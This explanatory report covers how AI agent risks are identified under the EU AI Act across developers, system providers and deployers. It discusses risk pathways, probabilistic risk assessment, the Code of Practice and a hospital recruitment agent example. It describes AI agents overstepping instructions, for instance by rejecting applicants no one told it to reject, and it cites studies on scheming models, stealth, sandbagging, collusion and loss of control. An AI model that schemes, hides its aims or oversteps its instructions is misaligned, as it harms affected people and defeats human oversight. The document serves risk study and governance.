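# From developers' AI risk pathways to deployers' scenarios and records

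## Who identifies the risks of an AI agent, and at what level of detail

An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and carries them out using software tools, with limited human involvement in each step. More than one organisation is usually involved in building and using it. For example, a public hospital might use an agent to read nurses' job applications, rank the applicants and book interviews. One company trained the agent's language model. A recruitment software firm wrote the agent's instructions, connected the model to email and a calendar, and sells the product under its own name. The hospital decides which vacancies the agent works on and which staff review the results. All three organisations can foresee some of the ways the agent might harm an applicant, but they see different parts of the problem and would describe it at different levels of detail.

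The company that trains the model is the *model developer*, which EU law calls the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software firm is the *system provider*, and the hospital is the *deployer*. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, attaches duties to these roles. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page depend on what an organisation does, not what kind of organisation it is. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital whose own programmers built the agent would be both provider and deployer, because a provider can put a system into service for its own use. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), in its analysis of Article 25 of the Act, notes that a deployer can also become a provider by fine-tuning or substantially modifying someone else's model.

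### A model with tools attached

In the April 2025 talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet described an agent as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding". Staes-Polet works at The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Warthon (2026), in *Agentic AI*, lists the parts of this added layer: access to tools, memory, a planning loop, permissions and guardrails.

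On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. Scaffolding is the ordinary software that acts on that text. When the model's output names a tool and supplies the details, such as an address and a message, the scaffolding runs the tool, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the task ends. With a connection to email, the model inside the hospital's agent can send four hundred unfair rejection letters instead of only drafting them. The possible harms therefore depend partly on components that the model developer neither built nor chose.

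The developer also sees little of where its model ends up. Developers distribute models through programming interfaces, direct downloads and even physical copies, according to recital 97 of the Act, in *AI Act Documents*. If others download the model, the developer may see nothing of what they do with it. A developer that serves the model through its own interface handles the requests, but it does not know the hospital's hiring rules or who checks the shortlist. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a large and growing group of firms that build on other companies' models, some specialising in finance, healthcare or cybersecurity and others making general-purpose tools. Gilmurray says in a podcast episode, *Governing AI Agents*, that one directory listed more than 1,300 agents by mid-2025, though on loose criteria.

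*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a small experiment that shows how much an agent's setting matters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote with trivial stakes, and nobody controlled for what differed between the two offices. Still, even after seeing the agent fail and then improve in its own offices, the developer had a poor guide to how it would perform at the newspaper.

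### Pathways, scenarios and a form

If no single party can describe all the risks, several have to share the work, and Staes-Polet proposed dividing it by level of detail. Model developers would map high-level risk pathways, more specific risk scenarios would follow, and deployers would do the last step, which is "just like filling in a form".

Staes-Polet did not say in the talk who writes the detailed scenarios. The talk previewed *Ahead of the Curve*, a report by Amin Oueslati and Staes-Polet that The Future Society published in June 2025. According to Gilmurray's second-hand account, the report assigns the scenarios to the system provider. The developer first uses the model's general capabilities to identify the broad ways in which people could misuse it or it could cause harm. The system provider then works out detailed scenarios based on its agent's users, connected systems and operating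 environment. The deployer might use templates from the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI supervision, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

Four terms keep these levels apart. The table applies each of them to the hospital's agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Who writes it, on The Future Society's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model tends to go beyond its instructions to reach a goal | Model developer |
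| Risk pathway | A general causal chain from a hazard, through intermediate events, to a harm | An agent takes a step nobody asked for; no person checks it in time; someone loses an opportunity | Model developer |
| Risk scenario | One specific instance of a pathway, with a named system, action, setting and affected people | Told to fill Friday's interview slots, the hospital's agent rejects every nurse who has not replied within an hour, including those in the middle of a shift | System provider |
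| Deployer's record | A document in which a deployer states the risks of its own use and its measures against them | The hospital's assessment names these applicants and requires a recruiter to approve each rejection | Deployer |

The pathway in the table would apply equally well to an agent that handles refunds, the example in AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. For that agent, the unrequested step might be a payment to the wrong customer. A pathway is useful to thousands of system providers because it shows them where to look for risks. It is too general to include the fact that nurses on shift answer their email late, so someone who knows hospitals has to add that.

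A pathway also falls short of the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The pathway in the table gives neither, since it has no figure for how often agents overstep, and losing "an opportunity" could mean a missed interview or a lost career. The scenario makes it possible to assess both, because the hospital can count its applicants and find out how many work shifts.

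The division is a think tank's reading of the law. Article 3 of the Act defines risk but not hazard, pathway or scenario. Parts of the division do have a firm legal basis. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights and send the authorities a "filled-out template". Under the Act, however, the deployer does not receive the system provider's scenarios as a finished list to copy into that template, and the phrase "filling in a form" makes the last step sound more clerical than it is. The hospital has to decide which applicants could suffer and how, and the form will not list a group the software firm overlooked, such as nurses on night shift.

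### The reasons for dividing the work

Staes-Polet justified the split by pointing to differences in the organisations' expertise, resources and information. Developers have the most expertise and resources, which would argue for leaving as much of the work as possible to them, but deployers know the most about the setting. Dividing the work by level of detail is an attempt to use the strengths of both.

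The case for involving organisations after the developer is that no single organisation has all the information needed to identify an agent's risks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model sits inside a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular environment, so risk identification has to continue during use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar account of the supply chain. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, yet they customise the models for the settings where harm occurs. The people at the end of the chain understand their own use best, but may not know of limitations found earlier.

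Some risks, however, are easier and safer to deal with once, in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data, where a fix by the developer is more reliable than a thousand overlapping safeguards by a thousand system providers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers a rule for dividing the work. Each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively, or substantially more than the others have. Under that rule, the developer should test whether the model tends to exceed instructions, and the hospital should find out when nurses read their email. Deployers should also ask the developer for additional information when they need it, which gives them a more active part than a form suggests.

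It is less clear whether deployers are ready to identify their share of the risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) counted the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge in public statements. Among the largest 100, the 13 developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged 8.1 risks on average and the 96 deployers 3.0. For the largest 1,000, the estimates were 5.7 and 1.2, although the developers' figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 9.0. The groups overlap, since almost every large company deploys AI, and a public statement is a weak measure of what a company's risk staff know. Developers also have more kinds of risk to discuss. This helps explain why they mentioned dangerous capabilities more often than others did, but it doesn't explain well why 85% of developers and only 43% of deployers acknowledged discrimination, a harm that reaches people when someone uses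 a system on them.

In interviews with providers, deployers and experts, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, or FRA (2025), also found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically. The finding covers providers as well as deployers, so it casts doubt on both the scenarios in the middle of the chain and the form at the end.

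A more basic objection is that separating provider from deployer does not match how organisations share responsibility for systems that keep changing. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) attributes this argument to the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. The paper also warns against the common mistake of treating a model's success on a fairness test as proof that the system around it is fair. The hospital's model might give identical CVs the same rank, but the agent could still disadvantage nurses on night shift because the one-hour deadline is in the software firm's instructions, not in the model.

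Dividing the work could also let some parties pass their share on to others. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, software companies in the United States have in some settings shifted risk management onto customers who had no practical control over the product. Staes-Polet seems to have had this danger in mind, and said that developers bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. This is probably the right way to read the proposal. The deployer's part is small because it can rely on the work of the other two, and it is not enough if they have not done that work.

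### Two chapters of one law

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model cover them, and the rules for both apply. Under Recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system, but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This distinction is hard to apply to real products, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes new definitions partly because laws now assign different duties for models and systems.

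Chapter V of the Act deals with models and focuses on what they can do. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce *systemic risk*, meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of organisations that use the model. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 gives them one way to do this. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

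Chapter III's requirements for high-risk systems take effect in stages from December 2027. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III. Employment is one of these areas, so the hospital's agent is high-risk. In his 2025 talk, Staes-Polet said it was still an open question when agents would count as high-risk. A provider might try to avoid that classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. To avoid it under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, the provider of a general-purpose agent must exclude high-risk uses explicitly and in all its materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the materials otherwise show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

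One agent can therefore fall under both chapters, one, or neither. If the hospital's agent runs on one of the most capable models, the developer has duties under Chapter V, and the software firm and the hospital have duties under Chapter III. If the same model runs in an agent that sorts a sales team's inbox, the developer's duties stay the same, but the Chapter III requirements probably no longer apply. A simple CV-ranking program with no general-purpose model would come under Chapter III alone. A company that builds on a compliant model can still have duties of its own, as AAIF notes. The AI Office oversees the models, and national market surveillance authorities oversee most high-risk systems, according to Warthon.

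The two chapters also direct attention to different harms. Chapter III is meant to protect people like a nurse who loses a job because of a one-hour deadline. Her case is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, because it does not depend on the most advanced capabilities and is confined to one hospital. It might count if the cause were a tendency in the model and thousands of employers used agents built on that model. A developer that looks only for what Chapter V requires will start from harms on that larger scale.

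## How model developers trace pathways from a capability to a harm

Developers usually begin a risk analysis with what a model can do. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), major developers share a short list of concerns, including that their models could help someone build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. They then test how well a model performs tasks related to each concern. These *capability evaluations* are the main way of analysing a model's risks.

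A capability usually causes harm only if somebody uses it and several safeguards fail, so a test score alone does not show whether a model will cause harm. Even a low score gives only limited reassurance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that testing sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because the model may have abilities that testers failed to bring out. Developers therefore need a way to describe the steps between a capability and a harm, including steps that no test has yet produced.

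Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers use it to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and how likely each sequence is. They can do this partly because a power plant consists of separate components with known failure rates. A neural network cannot be divided into such components, and there is little data on how a new model fails. The adapted method adds a systematic search for hazards at the start, still traces sequences of events, and uses broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities.

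### Searching for hazards

The search covers four groups of what Wisakanto and colleagues call "aspects" of an AI system:

- *Capabilities* are the tasks it can perform, such as planning, acting autonomously or using software tools.
- *Domain knowledge* is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in cybersecurity or human psychology.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings that allow the system to act, including its access to tools and the speed and scale at which it runs.
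- *Impact domains* are the places where harm occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

A pathway starts in a capability, a field of knowledge or an affordance, and ends in an impact domain. Each of these categories branches into narrower headings, down to individual hazards. Nobody can list every way in which a general-purpose model might cause harm, so the assessor samples from each branch. The listed hazards are illustrations, and the assessor has to add others from incident databases, catalogues of attack techniques and experts in the field. This approach covers many threats but examines each in less depth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

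Several exercises help the assessor find hazards under a heading. In *bottleneck analysis*, the assessor imagines one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level, leaves everything else unchanged, and asks which new harms become possible. Suppose the hospital's recruitment agent could also delete applications but was otherwise the same. A mistake that staff can now reverse might then become permanent.

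The assessor also looks separately for harms of competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and harms of incompetence, where it fails at its intended task. Standard measures such as accuracy catch many harms of incompetence. Harms of competence are harder to anticipate, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect them to be larger. The two can also combine, as when an agent fills Friday's interview slots by rejecting every slow replier. It fills the slots but misunderstands what the hospital wants from them.

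In a deeper assessment, the assessor also examines the aspects in pairs. Strong reasoning, detailed security knowledge and privileged access to a computer system might each look tolerable alone but make an attack possible only when combined. Combinations of three or more quickly become too numerous to check one by one, so for these the assessor relies on known and imagined threats.

### Tracing the chain in both directions

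After identifying a hazard, the assessor writes out how it could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues divide such a pathway into six elements and illustrate them with an agent that looks up answers in a store of documents. The table shows their example alongside the hospital's agent.

| Element | The document store | The hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent can add outside documents to its store | The model can act autonomously and has access to email |
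| Hazard close to the source | Someone plants a document containing false data or hidden instructions | The model takes a step nobody asked for |
| Intermediate step | The agent processes and stores the document | No person checks the step in time |
| Propagation | The agent later retrieves the document during routine work and acts on it | Agents at other employers, built on the same model, make the same mistake |
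| Hazard close to the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider | Suitable applicants drop out before a recruiter sees them |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security | Individuals' economic opportunities |

The assessor can build this chain from either end. In *forward chaining*, the assessor starts with the source and works out what could happen next, often with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go differently. In *backward chaining*, the assessor starts with the harm and works out what must have happened first, often with a fault tree, which branches into possible causes. A developer that starts from "can act autonomously" might never think of nurses, but if it starts from "a qualified applicant loses the chance of a job", it at least has to ask how an application can fail without anyone reading it. Backward chaining is also a check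 on the forward search, since a serious harm that no forward chain reaches suggests that the assessor has missed something.

The propagation step uses "operators" to describe how a harm spreads or changes. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system with a small bias against one group of patients. The errors build up as doctors use the system more (*accrual*). Other healthcare providers adopt similar models and make the same errors (*correlation*), and medical practice then adapts to rely on these models (*entrainment*). A bias that would be hard to notice in one clinic becomes a public health problem. This is probably the most useful part of the method for a developer whose model is inside thousands of products, because it gives a reason to take a small, local fault seriously.

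### Severity and likelihood in bands

The assessor then places each pathway in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood over a stated period, such as one or five years. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The selection below shows how it works.

| Severity | Deaths, from | Risk level at odds of 1 in 10 or more | Risk level at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Risk level at 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
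|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, tragic | 20 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, severe | 700 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Wisakanto and colleagues derive the death thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. They start at 21 because it produced practical bands, then multiply by 34 to get 714, by 55 to get 39,270, and so on up to about 503 million. They round these figures and set roughly equivalent thresholds for money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage. The formula makes the scale regular, but it is not evidence of how AI harms grow.

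The conversion table gives a 4 to both a likely accident that kills one person and a one-in-a-million disaster that kills 40,000. This reflects a judgement about how to compare common accidents with rare disasters. Multiplying deaths by probability gives at least 0.1 expected deaths for the accident and 0.04 for the disaster, so the equal rating is defensible, though a hospital and a national security agency might reasonably weigh the two differently.

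The severity scale starts high for everyday uses of AI. Its lowest band begins at one death, $10 million of damage or 300 people out of work for a year or more. The harm falls below that threshold if one nurse misses an interview, or even if several hundred do but soon find other jobs. The list of impact domains includes individuals' economic opportunities, but harm to those opportunities receives a severity score only after it has spread to many employers.

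The tables also contain two small mistakes. The "extreme" band for unemployment starts at 15,000 people, although the band below it starts at 12 million. No likelihood band covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Neither mistake affects the method, but anyone using the tables should check them first.

### A record of the reasoning

Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a spreadsheet workbook. At the time of their paper, it was an early "alpha" version in initial user testing. For each pathway, the assessor records the starting aspect, the main steps, the assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

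The assessor also fills in a description of the system, including its version, the assessor's level of access, and general assumptions such as "system has no direct internet access". This description may be more valuable than the scores. If a software firm later connects the model to the internet, anyone with the record can see which conclusions need another look, which they couldn't tell from a risk level alone.

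Each assessor on a team first makes separate estimates. Where these differ widely, the assessors compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree. The team then uses the highest remaining estimate. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, because an average could hide one serious pathway among many minor ones. Both rules guard against underestimating risk. But using the highest estimate also means that a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system, so readers should be careful when comparing report cards from teams of different sizes.

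The workbook offers eleven levels of thoroughness. The level it recommends for a standard assessment includes interactions between aspects but leaves out the propagation operators. A developer that follows this recommendation could therefore skip the step that traces how a biased hiring decision could spread from one employer to thousands.

### Loss of control as a chain of events

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a simpler scheme of hazard, event and consequence, in which the event is a change in circumstances that releases the hazard. For weapons and cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is an attack by someone using the model, and the consequence is mass casualties or damage to critical infrastructure. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it can serve good purposes as well as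 bad ones.

Loss of control needs a longer explanation, because it may involve no attacker and no single moment when things go wrong. Chin's gradual version runs as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that are capable at a wide range of tasks. This is the hazard.
2. Organisations adopt the systems widely because they are useful.
3. The systems displace people from jobs that used to support them. This is the event.
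4. People can no longer afford what they need to live.
5. They lose their autonomy. This is the consequence.

Writing out the steps shows where someone could intervene. The chain is difficult to stop at step 1 because most people want capable AI. Chin therefore places the main measures later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met, neither of which a model developer controls.

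Chin offers the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a historical parallel. Automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion from the US stock market in less than half an hour. The parallel is loose, because prices rebounded within that half-hour and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their autonomy. But it does show how a slow change can make a sudden failure possible, since trading firms had adopted the algorithms over years.

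In the sudden version, a developer builds and deploys a superintelligent AI whose aims conflict with people's, and the AI takes actions in the physical world that lead to human extinction. Chin bases the illustration on a work of fiction and accepts that some readers will find its details unrealistic. The usual argument for this risk, which does not depend on those details, is that a sufficiently capable system would seek power as a means to almost any goal, so catastrophe is the default outcome once such a system exists. The chain therefore has few intermediate steps where anyone could intervene. Chin's measures apply mostly at the beginning, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research.

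Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. The table gives the values from the paper's final summary.

| Dimension | Question | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the harm come from ability or from failure? | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause it? | AI | Variable |
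| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or do several interact? | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Do the steps follow in a line, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay mostly with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a reaction to an earlier effect? | First-order | First-order |

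The dimensions are meant to help people apply lessons from one risk to another. For example, if two risks both arise from interactions among several agents, a map of those interactions could help with both, even if the pathways have nothing else in common. The suggestions vary in quality. Chin recommends capability evaluations for harms that come from competence, and developers know how to run these. For harms that come from failure, Chin recommends creating trustworthy AI, which states a goal without giving a method. Many of the mistakes an agent might make in an ordinary office are failures of this second kind.

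### What the Code of Practice requires

No developer has to use either method. In the EU, the most detailed account of how to assess systemic risk is the Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a limited number of companies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two tracks by which a risk can enter a developer's assessment.

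On the open-ended track in Measure 2.1, the developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk to decide whether it is systemic.

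The Code's list of possible sources resembles the aspects in the workbook. It has 14 capabilities, 10 *propensities* (tendencies in a model's behaviour), and 13 affordances and features of the setting. Many apply directly to agents, including the ability to operate autonomously and use a computer, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the level of human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues also single out adaptive learning and coordination failures as sources that match the problems agents pose.

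The other track is a fixed list. Whatever the open-ended search finds, the developer must assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

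The fixed list keeps signatories from overlooking these four risks, but it may draw attention away from others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to risks such as violations of fundamental rights. The descriptions of the four specified risks barely mention those rights, except under manipulation. Signatories can still identify discrimination in hiring through the open-ended track, but only if it counts as systemic, and an ordinary recruitment error probably would not.

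Measure 2.2 requires the developer to write "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk, and lets the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Measure 3.3 then requires the developer to build on these scenarios with state-of-the-art *risk modelling*, which the Code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The Code also calls for estimates of probability and severity, in words or numbers.

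In the Code, a "scenario" is any situation in which a systemic risk might materialise. It need not name a product, a workplace or a group of people, so a developer's scenario under Measure 2.2 can be as general as a pathway. A software firm that receives one may wrongly assume that the detailed work is complete.

The Code also lets developers choose their modelling method. Wisakanto and colleagues offer their method as a way to meet the risk analysis requirements in an earlier draft of the Code. This flexibility makes sense while methods are changing, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. Two developers could both comply with the Code and produce pathways that nobody could usefully compare.

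### Testing the model with its tools

Appendix 3.2 of the Code is more specific about testing. A developer's tests must match how it expects people to use the model, including equivalent tools and scaffolding. The developer must consider products that it or others plan to build on the model. It must also consider how existing products use similar models, if it knows about them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model. For misuse risks, the testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.

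This rule addresses a weakness of testing a model alone, since a question-and-answer test will not show how often an agent sends an email too early. The developer must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and show how far results from the test setting hold outside it, for example by documenting how the two settings differ.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2. The practices it reports include changing how much computation a model may use during cybersecurity tests. This helps establish the most a model can do, but it is less informative about how an agent behaves on a routine task while a recruiter is busy with other work.

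The tests also depend on what the developer knows. A developer can give a model access to email and a calendar and see whether the model acts without permission, but cannot reproduce the recruitment firm's one-hour deadline if the firm adds that rule after the model's release. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to repeat the full assessment if the model's use or its integration into other systems changes substantially (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A new rule at one firm is unlikely to count as such a change.

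Commentators disagree about how much legal protection the Code gives a company that follows it. Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance creates a presumption that the developer has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that only official harmonised standards create that presumption, and that none yet exists for general-purpose models. The second reading seems closer to the Act, which allows developers to rely on a code to "demonstrate compliance" but grants the presumption only for following harmonised standards. The Code binds only its signatories, but other developers must still assess systemic risk, a duty the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

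### One developer's pathway and its reviewers' additions

A recent safety case from Google DeepMind is an example of how a developer uses a pathway in practice. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argues that a model used inside the company is unable to scheme, which here means to pursue its own aims while hiding them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined the argument.

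Google DeepMind's pathway to severe harm requires a model to have both *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and its circumstances, and *stealth*, the ability to act without detection. If severe harm requires both, then good evidence that the model lacks either one is also good evidence that it can't cause severe harm through this pathway. This makes the safety case practical, because the company can test for two abilities instead of predicting everything the model might do.

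The argument depends on the claim that no other route leads to severe harm, so the reviewers drew up their own pathways and compared them with the developer's. They concluded that "mundane unreliability" could also cause severe harm. A model with no hidden aims might make a bad mistake in an important system, and a test for scheming would not detect that. The reviewers also separated pathways that end in harm from *precursor pathways*, which weaken the defences that would otherwise stop it. A precursor might do no damage itself but make a later failure more likely and more serious.

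This is only one review, and it concerns a model inside an AI company, but it is better evidence for pathway analysis than any list of the method's advantages, because two groups looked at the same system and one found a route to harm that the other's theory had left out. That route also matters most to a hospital, since a recruitment agent can reject the wrong people without situational awareness or stealth.

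### What a checklist misses, and what depends on the assessor

A checklist can remind a developer to consider discrimination or cyberattacks, but it tends to contain harms that someone has already thought of. It also gives little information about how one problem leads to another, or which safeguard would stop that from happening. Pathway analysis can reveal combinations of ordinary-looking features that could lead to harm. It can also identify a step that several pathways share, where a single safeguard would do the most good.

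It is still unknown whether assessors find more hazards with the workbook than without it. Experts who reviewed the method for Wisakanto and colleagues liked that it traces in both directions and considers both competence and incompetence. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to measure how many hazards the method covers and how consistently different people apply it. In their own comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment highly on most criteria but "low" for enforcing objectivity.

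That rating seems fair. The assessor chooses which hazards to sample, decides when the sample is large enough, and often has no past cases to check a likelihood against. The workbook's examples may help, but they may also focus the assessor on familiar dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and warn that poor incentives could seriously distort them, which is a particular concern when a company assesses a product it wants to sell.

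Even a careful author can classify the same risk in two ways. Chin's detailed discussion of gradual loss of control lists its competency and order as "variable", but the summary at the end of the paper lists them as "competent" and "first-order". This particular difference matters little, but Chin's scheme links each label to different measures, so a similar difference in a real assessment could change what a company does. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each pathway shows only one of the ways a risk might develop.

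Disagreement can begin even earlier, over what counts as a hazard. Safety researchers have long recognised that an AI system may pursue a badly specified goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) asks whether developers should treat this as a hazard in any system, or only in one that is superintelligent and scheming. When the hospital's agent fills the interview slots in the wrong way, it is a textbook example of a hazard on the broader view but presents none on the narrower one. The paper finds no clear answer in current practice about which hazardous events a developer should identify.

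A written pathway can still be useful. Two assessors who disagree about a single overall score may have little to discuss, but if each has written down the steps, they can find the one they disagree about and look for evidence on it. This works only if somebody outside the original team can see the reasoning, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could.

### Where the developer's description stops

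A developer's pathway usually becomes vague when the model enters somebody else's product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on tendencies such as *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly in a test). This focus can hide the effect of how people configure a model, gain access to it and build it into other systems. The paper describes HAZID, an older engineering technique that could help. In a structured brainstorming session, participants list hazards, the events that could trigger them, the likely consequences and the controls already in place, and discussing those controls soon leads them to ask who operates them.

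The Code partly fills this gap. It covers models rather than the systems built from them, but developers should still consider those systems as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They must also report their assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model. However, developers decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly on the basis of capability. For each of the four specified risks, they must set thresholds in terms of what the model can do. Other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, are optional. A developer could therefore describe in detail how organisations might misuse its model's autonomy, and then release the model on the basis of a capability score.

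Many of the pathways in Chin's paper contain steps that no model developer controls, and Chin concludes that risk management is also necessary at the system and societal levels. Risk management is less mature at those levels than among the leading developers.

In the hospital's case, the developer might find in testing that its model sometimes acts before receiving approval, and does so more often when the task has a deadline. It could trace a pathway from that tendency to a lost opportunity and warn that the harm might recur wherever companies build similar agents. The pathway would still include a step in which nobody checks the agent's work in time. Whether that happens at the hospital depends on how many recruiters are on duty and what else they are doing that day.

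## How probabilities are put on a pathway, and why they change with the deployment

Every step in a pathway has a probability, including the step in which nobody at the hospital checks the agent's work in time. We can estimate the size of the risk from those probabilities, how often the chain of events could start, and how much harm it would do.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call this *risk estimation*, and they call its combination with scenario building *risk modelling*. They argue that both parts are necessary, because people need estimates to weigh a risk against its costs and benefits, and scenarios to see how a capability could lead to a harm.

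### The basic formula

Much the same team, based mainly at the non-profit SaferAI, has published a method for producing such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often a chain of events could start, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it then causes:

> expected yearly harm = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × H

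N is the number of occasions in a year on which the chain could start. p₁ is the probability of the first step, p₂ is the probability of the second step *if the first has happened*, and so on up to the last step, k. H is the average harm when every step happens.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital's agent handles 2,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 100 without instructions to do so. A recruiter misses 1 in 10 of these rejections, and half of the applicants whose rejections are missed do not get back into the competition in time. Then 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the hospital should expect one applicant a year, on average, to lose the chance of a job, though some years might have none or three.

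Because of the condition in italics, the recruiter's 1 in 10 has to be the miss rate for wrongful rejections, which may look much like ordinary ones. A recruiter who spots nearly every garbled email could still miss most wrongful rejections.

Sometimes more than one route leads to the same harm. If an application has a 10% chance of failing by one route and an independent 10% chance of failing by another, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

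### From a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios that represents the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on standard tests.
5. Estimate how each quantity changes as the AI becomes more capable.
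6. Combine the results into an overall estimate.

Their scenarios specify a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, but no particular organisation, so they are closer to a developer's pathways than to the hospital's scenario about nurses.

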